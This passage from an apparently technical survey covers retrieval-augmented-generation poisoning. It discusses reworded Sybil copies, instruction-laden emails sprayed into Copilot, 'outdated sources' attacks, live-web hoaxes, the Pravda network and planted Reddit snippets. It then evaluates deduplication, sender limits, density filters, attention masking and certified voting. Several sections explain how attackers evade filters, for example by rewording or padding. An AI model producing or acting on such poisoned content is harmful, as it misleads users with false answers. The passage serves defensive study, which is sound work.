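The instructions shared by all the chunks limit how widely the chunks spread across topics, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the heading and the instructions each contribute a vector to the chunk's embedding, and that these vectors are at right angles and equally long. Each chunk then has a similarity of 0.71 to its own topic, and any two chunks have a similarity of 0.5. If the instructions contribute three times as much as the heading, the similarity to the topic falls to 0.32 and the similarity between chunks rises to 0.9. Longer instructions therefore make the email harder to retrieve and its sections easier to recognise as copies.

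### Breadth and depth

An attacker can use many positions for breadth, covering many topics so that some chunk matches almost any question, or for depth, placing several versions of one text on a single topic so that they fill the top-k results for that topic.

Suppose 3% of an employee's questions are about each of 20 workplace topics, and the other 40% are about other things. Suppose also that a chunk on one of these topics reaches the top-k for half of the questions on that topic. The search then returns an email with one such chunk for 1.5% of all questions, and an email with 20 chunks, one on each topic, for 30%. Over five independent questions, the chance that the search returns the email at least once is 7% with one chunk and 83% with 20.

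Each question usually retrieves only one of the 20 chunks, which is enough because an instruction has to reach the model only once. A hub is meant to get similar coverage with a single chunk, but the attacker has to optimise that chunk against the embedding model, whereas Aim Labs only had to think of headings.

Covering many topics does little for an attacker who wants customers to believe that the X200 has a one-year warranty, since the claim matters only when a customer asks about the warranty. That attacker needs several chunks that rank high for that one question. Suppose the ten best legitimate chunks score 0.84, 0.81, 0.79, 0.77, 0.76, 0.73, 0.72, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.67. The attacker adds six reworded copies of the false page, which score 0.80, 0.78, 0.75, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.68. Four of the copies reach the top ten and push out the four weakest legitimate chunks.

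The fifth copy, at 0.71, would have reached the top ten by itself. It fails because the better copies have already displaced the lowest-scoring legitimate chunks. With ten places, the first copy has to outscore the tenth-best legitimate chunk, the second the ninth-best, and the fifth the sixth-best, which scores 0.73.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, ran this kind of contest on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with 21 million Wikipedia passages. (In security, "Sybil" means one party posing as many.) For each question, Llama 3.1 8B wrote six differently worded passages supporting the same false answer. On average, 4.0 of the six reached the top ten with one search set-up and 3.75 with another. The planted passages had an advantage because Lee and Kim put them directly among the reranker's candidates, skipping the first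 stage of the search.

Still, a passage supporting the right answer remained in the top ten for 90% of questions, so the model's false answers were rarely due to a complete lack of evidence.

### Does repetition persuade the model?

Filling more places removes competing evidence and also repeats the claim. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested the effect of repetition alone by keeping the question and the legitimate passages fixed and adding between zero and three poisoned passages. On Natural Questions, the output of Qwen2.5 7B contained the false answer in 6.4% of cases with no poisoned passages, 48.4% with one, 54.3% with two and 57.8% with three.

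The attack succeeded 48% of the time with one passage and 57% with three. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, where each extra poisoned text replaced a clean one, success rose from the same 48% to 84% with three. The models and texts were different, but the comparison suggests that extra copies help mostly by displacing other passages.

Lee and Kim's contexts also always contained six planted passages, two passages that supported the right answer, and two others. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 72B. The last two rows come from a smaller set of 500 questions.

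| Planted passages in the context | Correct answer | Attacker's answer | No answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 1% | 20% | 32% |
| Reworded, about four on average | 35% | 18% | 14% | 33% |
| Reworded, six | 19% | 21% | 36% | 24% |
| Reworded, six (500 questions) | 19% | 23% | 31% | 27% |
| Identical, six (500 questions) | 16% | 4% | 38% | 41% |

Increasing the planted passages from about four to six hardly raised the number of times the model gave the attacker's answer, but it nearly halved the correct answers and more than doubled the refusals. Planting more passages may therefore be more useful for suppressing a correct answer than for planting a false one. The "another answer" column is too high because the scoring required an exact match, so some correct answers in an unexpected form were counted as wrong.

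The six identical copies produced the attacker's answer in only 4% of cases, though they prevented about as many correct answers as the reworded passages did. One explanation is that a model treats differently worded passages as independent evidence. Another is that the copied passage was sometimes flawed. In a hand check of 100 reworded groups, 24 fell short of the strictest standard for supporting the false answer. A flaw in a copied passage appears in all six copies, whereas six different passages are less likely to share it. Lee and Kim didn't test one passage on its own, so their results don't show whether five extra copies add anything.

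Exact copies were far more persuasive in the tests by Schuster and colleagues. Repeating a social media user's table moved the answer probabilities by 30 percentage points on average, enough to outweigh a government source. Attributing the second copy to a different user increased the shift only to 34 points. When a single table named both users as its sources, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government source. They seem to have responded much more to the repeated text than to the number of people behind it.

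Schuster and colleagues used fictional facts and made the models choose between two answers, so repetition could break a tie. Lee and Kim used real questions, about which a model may already have some information, and their prompt allowed it to decline to answer.

Other results are also mixed. In *CUE-R*, an experiment described in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), duplicating a retrieved passage word for word did not change overall accuracy. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B received documents that contradicted its initial answer. With one or two documents, changing the answer took distinct evidence, but with three to ten, paraphrases of the same evidence changed it more often than distinct documents did. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tested models in a simulated news feed, and repetition specifically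 raised the perceived truth of a claim in only one of them, the small Gemma 3 4B.

Repetition can clearly sway some models, but the evidence here doesn't justify a fixed adjustment for it. The effect of the first poisoned passage is much better established.

### Removing duplicates

If many positions come from many copies, the obvious response is to delete the copies. Removing exact duplicates did nothing against PoisonedRAG. Near-duplicate removal also catches copies with small changes. A common measure of similarity, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the total number of distinct words across both.

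Rewording easily defeats this measure. "The X200 warranty lasts one year" and "Buyers of an X200 are covered for twelve months" have 14 distinct words between them and share only "X200", so their similarity is 1/14, or 0.07. A language model can produce such versions in seconds. When Lee and Kim set the threshold at 0.60, the filter caught every group of identical copies but none of the reworded groups.

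Comparing embeddings is more effective, because rewording keeps the meaning. But legitimate passages on the same subject also have similar embeddings.

| Embedding similarity that triggers the filter | Reworded groups caught | Legitimate same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

A threshold of 0.95 is a weaker compromise than it looks, because the last column counts pairs, and their number grows quickly. A manufacturer with 20 pages about the X200 has 190 pairs, so about three would trigger a false alarm, and probably more if the pages share standard wording. The attacker in this test also wasn't trying to avoid an embedding filter, whereas the later CamoDocs attack tries to do so by spreading its documents out.

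A filter that finds two near-duplicates must choose which to keep. "The X200 warranty lasts two years" and "The X200 warranty lasts three years" have a Jaccard similarity of 5/7, or 0.71, so the word filter would treat a correction as a copy of the page it corrects. If the system always keeps the newer page, an attacker can copy the manual, change one number and have the filter delete the original. Always keeping the older page would block legitimate updates. Schuster and colleagues similarly warn against removing duplicates without regard to their source.

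Removing all but one copy also leaves the most damaging one. When Li and colleagues tested this on groups of similar retrieved passages, the attack still succeeded 45% to 49% of the time, about as often as with one poisoned passage in their controlled test. The attack succeeded 58% of the time without a defence, and at least 54% of the time with embedding-based duplicate removal or MMR, which reranks results for diversity.

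Their own method, CoordGuard, removes the whole group. This cut the attack's success rate to 17%, but it lowered the share of correct answers from 33% to 19% when there was no attack. In 80% of the cases where it made a legitimate answer worse, the group it removed consisted of the passages supporting the right answer.

*CleanBase* (2026) searches the entire index for such groups before anyone asks a question. It links each document to its nearest neighbours, keeps only the unusually strong links, and flags groups whose documents are all strongly linked to one another. This targets depth, but it might also catch a sprayed email if the repeated instructions dominate the embeddings, as in the calculation above, where the chunks had a similarity of 0.9. Chunks that are mostly about their own topics would be harder to find.

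### Limits per sender

A limit on each sender ignores wording, so rewording doesn't get around it. Its effect depends on where the operator applies it.

A system might allow only one chunk from each sender into the top-k. In the warranty example, this would remove three of the four false chunks and free their places for legitimate ones. That should help considerably against false answers, given how much displacement contributed in the PoisonedRAG experiments. But it would do almost nothing against EchoLeak, because the email needed only one place for each question.

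An operator could limit the index to one chunk from each external email. In the breadth example, this would cut the share of questions that retrieve the email from 30% to 1.5%. It would also make most of a customer's long contract or report unsearchable. The operator could instead set a higher limit, or apply the limit only to senders who have never corresponded with the company.

Either limit works only if new identities are hard to get. The attacker can split the 20 topics among 20 email addresses, which is the other form of spraying that Ravia describes. Grouping senders by domain would stop an attacker with 20 addresses at one small company, but not one using a free email service that genuine customers also use. On the open web, the attacker can spread the copies over several sites. Per-source limits are therefore most useful in systems where an administrator creates the accounts, such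 as a staff wiki or a supplier portal.

### What later disclosures show about the fix

A year after EchoLeak, the security company Varonis disclosed another way to steal data through Copilot. In *SearchLeak* (2026), the attacker sent the victim a link to Copilot's search page, with instructions in the part of the address that normally contains the search terms. One click made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and files. The data again left through an image request to a Microsoft service that the page's security rules allowed, this time Bing instead of Teams.

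Microsoft's advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, published on 4 June 2026, rates the flaw critical. The flaw's base score is only 6.5, though, partly because the victim has to click. The advisory lists no exploitation and says Microsoft has fully mitigated the problem. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, another first-hand account, describes further Copilot flaws under CVE-2026-24299, including a way to send data out through an HTML preview. Microsoft has patched those as well.

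The EchoLeak fix evidently blocked one way to get data out and left others open. SearchLeak doesn't show whether a sprayed email would still reach the context, because the attack's instructions arrived through a link and didn't have to rank in the search results.

Blocking image requests also doesn't affect retrieval, so an email that reaches the context can still distort an answer even if no data can leave. Reddy and Gujral recommend strictly separating external emails from internal documents in the context, and they mention reports that Microsoft added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. Such a restriction would directly stop spraying from outside, but Copilot has to read external email when an employee asks it to summarise a customer's complaint.

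## Recency and popularity: false claims in web-search answers

A company can decide who writes to its wiki, but a chatbot that searches the web answers from pages that almost anyone can publish. Web search engines rank pages by recency (how new a page is) and popularity (how many links, votes or matching pages support it), as well as by relevance to the query. Recency and popularity usually improve the results, but an attacker can imitate both.

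### Why search engines favour new and popular pages

If the pump manufacturer extends its warranty, last year's warranty page becomes wrong, but its relevance score stays the same. Web search lets a chatbot keep up with such changes. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that many chatbots with web search could answer factual questions about same-day news with 94% to 96% accuracy.

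A simple way to favour new pages is to add a bonus that shrinks with age:

score = relevance + w × 2^(−age / h)

Here w is the bonus for a brand-new page and h is the time the bonus takes to halve. Suppose w is 0.15 and h is one year, and a customer asks about the X200 warranty.

| Page | Relevance | Age | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual: the warranty lasts two years | 0.82 | 2 years | 0.04 | 0.86 |
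| Forum post: the warranty lasts one year | 0.75 | New | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The forum post matches the question less well than the manual but ranks first. Any brand-new page with a relevance above 0.71 would outrank the manual. If neither page changes for a year, the manual narrowly outranks the post again, so an attacker has to keep publishing. Real search engines use more complicated formulas and tend to give recency the most weight when the question is time-sensitive.

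Popularity is useful because a link or an upvote suggests that somebody found a page helpful. Several pages that agree are also stronger evidence than one, provided that their authors worked independently. If three pages are each wrong 20% of the time, all three are wrong together only 0.8% of the time if they are independent, but 20% of the time if two of them copied the third. A system that counts agreeing pages without accounting for copying will overestimate the evidence.

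### Real dates, written dates and claims that other sources are outdated

A search engine can record when its crawler first saw a page, and the page's author can't edit that record. But the record does little against newly published false claims, because the pages that make them really are recent.

A date written in the text is easier to fake. Publishers have long changed the "last updated" line on old pages after fixing a typo, so that search engines treat the pages as new. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether this trick works on language models used as rerankers. Seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, each ranked 100 passages for a query. The researchers then put an invented publication date in front of every passage. The lowest-ranked passage got 2025, the next one up got 2024, and so on to 1926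 for the top passage. The models then ranked the dated passages again.

The average date of the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years more recent, depending on the model and the set of queries. Each rank corresponded to one year, so a shift of 4.8 years means that the passages in the new top ten had previously averaged rank 10.3, compared with 5.5 for an unchanged top ten. One passage moved 95 places. Llama 3 8B was the most affected, and GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B were the least affected.

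These figures may overstate the effect of the dates. The old top ten were given the oldest dates, so any reshuffling would make the new top ten look more recent, even if the model ignored the dates. A second run with the dates in the opposite order would help separate recency bias from ordinary instability. In another test, the models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. Dating the passage a model had preferred 1980 and the other 2025 reversed up to 25% of the choices on average. That test has a similar weakness, because choices could only switch toward the newer date.

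An attacker can also leave out dates and state that the other sources are outdated. This targets the model that writes the answer more than the search ranking. *The RAG Paradox* and *ToxicRAG* both used versions of this idea. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an attack called CorruptRAG around it in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The attacker has to know the correct answer and adds one document per question. The document starts with a copy of the question, names the correct answer and dismisses it as coming from outdated sources, then states that the latest data support the false answer. In a second version, a language model rewrites these statements as a short, coherent passage, which should also affect answers to related questions.

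CorruptRAG succeeded 84% to 98% of the time on four GPT models from 2023 and 2024, in tests that used 100 questions from each of the usual three datasets and retrieved the top five results. A single PoisonedRAG text succeeded 52% to 83% of the time. The search returned both kinds of text for nearly every question, so the difference must come from how the models used them.

CorruptRAG also worked about as well when the system retrieved 30 texts instead of five, although extra clean texts usually weaken an attack. Adding more documents with the correct answer lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 69% to 14%, but lowered CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%. CorruptRAG probably holds up better because its text attributes the correct answer to outdated sources, so every honest document that gives this answer seems to fit that explanation.

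The attack may depend less on recency than its wording suggests. It still worked when the researchers deleted either "outdated" or "latest" and kept the other word. An explicit rejection of the correct answer may be persuasive whatever the stated reason.

Filtering out documents that describe other sources as outdated would also remove genuine corrections. When the manufacturer extends its warranty, for example, a good support page will say that the old period no longer applies. A language model that checked documents for attacks flagged only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts on Natural Questions but 20% of the clean ones, which is worse than random guessing.

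### Invented facts on the live web

In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain got a false claim into answers from ChatGPT and Google with 20 minutes of work. He told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had posted an article on his personal website, which gets little traffic, about the technology journalists who are best at eating hot dogs. The article described a South Dakota contest that never took place. Germain's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* reports that both products then named him the champion when people asked.

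Nobody else had written about hot-dog eating among technology journalists, so no other page could contradict the article. Researchers call a topic like this, on which people can search but find little or no reliable material, a data void. In the terms of the embedding experiments, corpus competition was close to zero. The test therefore shows how quickly a false page can fill a data void, but not whether it could displace reliable information.

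Chinese state television made a similar point in its consumer-rights broadcast of 15 March, using an invented product called the Apollo-9. According to aritang, somebody repeated the attack the next day with a different fake product, and it worked again. One seller in the broadcast said that merchants also use these methods to smear competitors. Bulk-publishing services place hundreds of articles a day for a few dozen yuan each, so it is cheap to keep adding new pages.

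Chatbots have since identified both hoaxes as fake. In a comment on Schneier's (2026) post about Germain's test, *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a reader quoted an answer from the chatbot Grok that called the hot-dog article deliberately fake. AI models now identify the Apollo-9 as a fake because news coverage of the broadcast supplies information that was previously missing, but a hoax that nobody exposes gets no such coverage.

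There may also be no detailed pages about a new company except its own. The marketing company Ahrefs set up a website for a fictional business and published conflicting articles about it elsewhere. Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* disputes Ahrefs's interpretation of the results, but reports that detailed false stories spread faster in AI answers than the facts on the official site. A detailed story may answer questions that the official site doesn't address.

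In research reported in June 2026, Lasso Security, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, tried a harder subject, one that already has plenty of honest coverage. Its researchers took an otherwise legitimate health article and added the fabricated claim that colloidal silver, a liquid with suspended silver particles, is a scientifically backed treatment. In the CloudTweaks interview *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026), researcher Eliya Saban said that the false page competed with ten legitimate sources from a search engine.

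The team tried 17 techniques from generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing pages so that AI systems will find, use and cite them. Examples include an authoritative tone, statistics and references to experts. Four of the five models promoted the claim under at least one technique. Against one model, the best technique succeeded in 92% of runs and a combination of two in 98%, as scored by another AI model.

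Every model received the same material, so these rates measure whether a model accepts a false page it has been given. They provide little evidence of how often a new health website would rank high enough to be retrieved. Some models endorsed the claim even when given ten better sources, so an attacker doesn't always need a void. Other models retrieved the page, sometimes cited it, and still rejected the claim.

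Popularity signals also helped here. Saban singled out the endorsement technique, in which a few other pages refer to the false claim so that several sources seem to support it. Some answers repeated the claim without citing the page it came from, so a user who checked the listed sources would find nothing wrong with them.

Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* reports that search agents returned the attacker's answer for about 80% of queries in controlled tests. The share fell to nearly 25% when the poisoned documents competed with more than 100,000 clean ones.

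### Adding a comment to a popular page

An attacker can comment on a page that is already popular instead of trying to make a new page popular. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies agents that run many searches and write a long report with citations. Such an agent's searches are hard to predict, but the pages it will find are easier to predict. The researchers gave three open systems 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription or choosing an antivirus program. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites where users write the content, mainly Reddit. On nearly every topic, at least one of these pages turned up for several questions.

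For each topic, the researchers picked the page that appeared most often and added about 13 words to its search snippet, the short extract a search engine shows with each result. The added words promoted an invented product or business. The researchers simulated this by changing what the agents received, without posting anything on the real web.

| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports that named the invented entity | Share among runs that retrieved the page |
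|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

People tend to quote the last column. Truelogic's *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers* says that 13 words can insert recommendations into 38% to 51% of research sessions, but the figure for all sessions is 22% to 37%, which is still high for one comment. When the agents read whole Reddit threads that ended with a longer text of about 130 words, 18% to 31% of reports named the invented entity.

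Results varied widely by topic. STORM recommended an invented roadside-assistance service every time it retrieved the altered page, but never recommended an invented cryptocurrency investment. Questions about weight-loss supplements rarely led to the same user-written page twice, perhaps because health authorities dominate those results. These differences are rough because each topic had only a handful of questions.

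All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers could not test commercial products without polluting the live web, so they could only count what those products cited. User-written pages made up 12% of citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research, so the exposure of commercial products probably varies widely. After an early version of the paper appeared, several online communities reported that they had been targets of real attacks of this kind and had changed their moderation.

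### The Pravda network

The best-known case of false claims spread by sheer volume is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing their own. They published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people read them. The Decoder found that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, and warned of "LLM grooming".

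NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested this a month later. It asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Grok, about 15 false stories that the network had spread. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time.

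Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. They attribute the citations mainly to data voids, because all 34 answers that cited Pravda came from the ten prompts about narrow claims, such as specific stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, and none came from the three about widely debunked claims.

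Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for publishing neither its full set of prompts nor its scoring rules, for choosing obscure questions, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. But the choice of questions can't explain the whole gap. Five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard's report and produced 160 of the answers. Even if all 21 false answers had come from those five prompts, the rate would be 13%, well below 33%.

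The rest of the gap could come from differences in scoring, products or timing. NewsGuard included smaller chatbots such as Inflection's Pi and You.com's assistant. It also published its findings almost seven weeks before the second test, so its own debunking, the press coverage and any fixes by the companies could already have changed the answers, as happened with the Apollo-9.

The second study is also smaller than its 416 answers suggest, because the researchers asked each chatbot each question four times in each country, and most of the chatbots nearly always gave the same kind of answer. The averages also combine products with very different results. Copilot gave 104 of the answers and almost all the Pravda citations, and nearly a third of its answers cited the network. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, but hardly ever cited Pravda.

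Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, which leaves about 17 false answers without one. Citations alone don't show where the false claims in those answers came from. The chatbots may have relied on other sites or on their training, or they may have used a Pravda page without citing it, as some models did with Lasso's health article.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Alyukov and colleagues use "grooming" to mean placing claims in training data, and they reason that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations for all kinds of questions. NewsGuard's report describes an attempt to infiltrate the data that chatbots retrieve. A Pravda link that appears only for obscure questions is weak evidence of an effect on training, but it is what we would expect if the network succeeds in search results wherever it has little competition.

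The two sides also disagree about intent. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a campaign to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas the Pravda sites copy everything. Lawfare argues that propagandists do exploit voids, by repeating particular terms across many sites until AI systems pick them up. A network that publishes millions of articles could fill many voids without targeting any, so the pattern of citations fits either account. Neither audit compared the chatbots' answers with and without the Pravda pages in the search results, which would have shown whether the network changed the answers or merely appeared beside claims available elsewhere.

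Maristany de las Casas's *Talking points* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. Nearly one in five answers cited Russian state-controlled outlets, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. In July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested six chatbots on recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the stories, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

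| Audit | Chatbots | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 10 | On 15 false stories from the network | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 | 13 prompts, 32 answers to each | 5% supported a false claim, 8% cited Pravda |
| Maristany de las Casas | 4 | 300 prompts on the war in Ukraine | Nearly 20% cited Russian state outlets |
| NPR | 6 | 30 questions on 15 false stories | About 75% debunked the claim |

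These results don't form a trend, because citing a source is different from presenting its claims as true and each audit used its own questions. NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search, counting a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. By that measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

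Evidence that data voids contribute to false answers has grown stronger since 2025. The researcher Morgan Wack told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. A question with good coverage in English may have few reliable sources in another language. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* found lower accuracy in Hindi and traced it to the search results rather than to the models' abilities.

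### Search results and training data

A false claim can reach an answer through a page the system retrieves or through text in the model's training data. The security researcher Stoner points out that an attack on training data has to start months or years before it takes effect and get past the developer's filters. A retrieved page can change an answer as soon as the search engine indexes it.

Germain's hoax almost certainly worked through search, although Schneier's post about it is called *Poisoning AI Training Data*. According to the Grok answer quoted in the post, the chatbots picked up the claim within about 24 hours, far too fast for a company to train and release a new model. The later corrections were also fast. Removing or outranking a false page can correct a retrieved answer, but a claim learned in training may persist even after every copy has disappeared from the web.

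Asking the same question with web search switched off would help show whether a false claim comes from search results or from the chatbot's training. If the chatbot still gives the false answer, the claim probably comes from training. None of the audits in the table reports this comparison, so they can't show how much of the Pravda network's material the models learned in training.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, reports that the model's developers removed the Pravda network's domains from their training data. Training can also help. Wack and other researchers found that models may do much better on false stories once fact-checks of those stories enter their training data.

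### Where promotion ends

Writing a page so that AI systems can find and quote it is ordinary marketing. A pump manufacturer that states the warranty period in a clear sentence with the product's name and the date uses the same techniques as the colloidal silver page, so the techniques alone can't separate marketing from poisoning. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026), a test of defences, draws the line at "information-distorting" optimisation, which uses these techniques to spread misinformation.

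A page can mislead without stating anything false. For example, a company might publish a list of the best pumps that ranks its own first and hides who wrote it. An employee might pose as a customer in a Reddit comment, or ten websites with one owner might recommend each other. These pages create a false impression that independent people agree. Hidden instructions to the model are more clearly illegitimate. Saban cites a February 2026 Microsoft report on about 50 prompts from 31 companies, hidden in "Summarize with AI" buttons, that instructed assistants to recommend those companies.

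On 24 June 2026 Google began a spam update that, according to Truelogic, enforces its policy against manipulating AI answers. The policy gives Google grounds to demote a page but doesn't make a planted comment easier to spot. In the Cornell Tech simulations, a language model scored snippets with planted text as slightly more fluent than genuine ones, so a filter for unnatural text would tend to remove genuine snippets rather than planted ones.

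Companies also correct individual answers. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. Microsoft said it encourages users to check the sources. DuckDuckGo, whose summaries did better than Bing's and worse than Google's, said it asks users to flag bad answers and fixes them continuously. Google updated some answers but rejected NPR's method, arguing that many of the supposed failures gave useful context and that the queries were "rare".

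Rare queries have the fewest reliable pages, and a false page has the best chance of influencing the answers to them. These queries may well matter little for a search engine's average quality, but an attacker who sells an unknown supplement or spreads a new rumour needs to reach only the people who ask about it.

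## Defences that filter, separate or vote on retrieved documents

Once a false page has reached the top-k, the operator can still try to limit the damage before the model writes its answer. Software can drop passages that look suspicious, stop passages from influencing one another, or have the model answer from each passage alone and combine the answers. Tran and colleagues call dropping passages a proactive defence because it keeps them away from the model. They call separation and voting passive because these methods let some poison reach the model and are meant to limit its effect.

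### Filtering by word density

The filters described so far look for copied query words, hubs, near-duplicates or hidden text. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, add a guess at the answer. A PoisonedRAG text has to match the question and also promote the false answer, so a short passage ends up crowded with words from both. Their filter, FilterRAG, measures this crowding:

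1. The system retrieves more passages than it needs.
2. A small language model answers the question from each passage alone.
3. The filter joins the question to that answer and finds every word in the passage that is close in meaning to a word in the joined text.
4. It counts how often those words occur in the passage and divides by the number of different words in the passage.
5. It drops any passage whose result reaches a threshold, normally 0.2, and sends the best of the rest to the main model.

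Suppose a false passage contains 40 different words, and words related to the X200, its warranty and "one year" occur 12 times in it. The density is 12/40, or 0.30, so the filter drops the passage. A manual page with 12 such occurrences and 100 different words has a density of 0.12, so the filter keeps it.

When GPT-4o wrote the answers, the filter cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 93% to 9% on HotpotQA, from 83% to 8% on MS-MARCO and from 86% to 3% on Natural Questions. The attacker's chosen answer also appeared for 9%, 5% and 2% of questions on a clean corpus, so most of the remaining successes weren't due to the attack. With the filter, accuracy under attack was 82%, 84% and 77%, compared with 91%, 87% and 83% without the filter or any poison.

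The test was easy because every search returned two poisoned and two clean passages, and the system needed two. Most real searches return no poison, so every passage the filter drops is a clean one. The filter is also sensitive to its threshold. On MS-MARCO with GPT-4, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 cut attack success from 9% to 5% but accuracy from 84% to 62%, while raising it to 0.3 increased attack success to 20%. A second version replaces the threshold with a trained classifier that also uses perplexity and the small model's confidence. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy to between 80% and 90%, but it was trained on poisoned texts of the same kind as those in the test.

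Edemacu and colleagues tested only against PoisonedRAG, and their attacker didn't know about the filter. An attacker who did know could add 60 words about pumps to the false passage, which would lower its density from 0.30 to 0.12. The padding might also lower the passage's search ranking slightly. A legitimate FAQ entry that asks how long the X200 warranty lasts and answers in one line would have a very high density, so the filter might remove the clearest statement of the right answer.

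### Separating passages inside the model

In a language model, attention lets each token's internal representation draw on the tokens before it. So if the manual comes before the false wiki page in the prompt, the representation of the wiki page depends partly on the manual. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland argue in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) that such links between documents make poisoning more effective.

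The defence Sparse Document Attention RAG (SDAG) changes the attention mask, the grid that determines which tokens can draw on which. A token in a retrieved document can draw on the operator's instructions and on earlier tokens in its own document, but not on any other document. The question comes after the documents, and tokens in the question and answer can still draw on everything before them. The model therefore still processes the false claim, but compares it with the claims in the unpoisoned documents only when it reaches the question.

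Dekel and colleagues tested SDAG with three open models of seven to eight billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and 21 million Wikipedia passages. SDAG substantially reduced attack success and often improved accuracy. Against a single poisoned document, it consistently beat both existing defences in the comparison. One of those defences looks for groups of similar documents, which is little use when only one is poisoned. Against several poisoned documents, combining SDAG with an existing defence worked best.

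It is less clear why SDAG works. In the main single-document test, the poisoned document came last, right before the question. Each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the honest documents could not have attended to the poisoned one even without the defence. The benefit must have come from stopping the poisoned document from attending to the honest ones, or the honest ones from attending to each other. Results were similar when the poisoned document appeared elsewhere in the prompt.

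Unlike a filter, SDAG has no threshold for an attacker to stay under. An attacker can still write more persuasive documents or add more of them. Dekel and colleagues also found that poisoned documents worked better when their embeddings were close to those of the honest documents, and an attacker can aim for this if the system shows its sources. SDAG lowered accuracy on clean data, but a short round of extra training recovered the loss. Only an operator who runs the model can change its mask, so a company that rents a model through an API can't use SDAG.

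### The voting guarantee

RobustRAG, the defence Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, separates passages more completely. The model answers the question from each passage alone, and software then combines the answers. A poisoned passage can corrupt only the answer that comes from it.

The simplest way to combine answers is a vote, which suits multiple-choice questions. The table shows the result of a vote among ten passages when all the poisoned passages support the same false answer. The vote excludes passages with no relevant information.

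| Honest passages with the right answer | Honest passages that abstain | Poisoned passages | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 3 | The right answer wins, 7 to 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | Tie, 5 to 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | The false answer wins, 6 to 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | The right answer wins, 2 to 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | Tie, 1 to 1 |

This arithmetic allows a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. Suppose the limit is k′ poisoned passages. The operator's software counts the votes of the honest passages that would remain in the top-k. If the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by more than k′ votes, k′ poisoned passages can't overturn it, whatever they contain. This holds even if the attacker knows the question, the model and every detail of the defence. Most defences, by contrast, have been shown to work only against the attacks that researchers thought to try.

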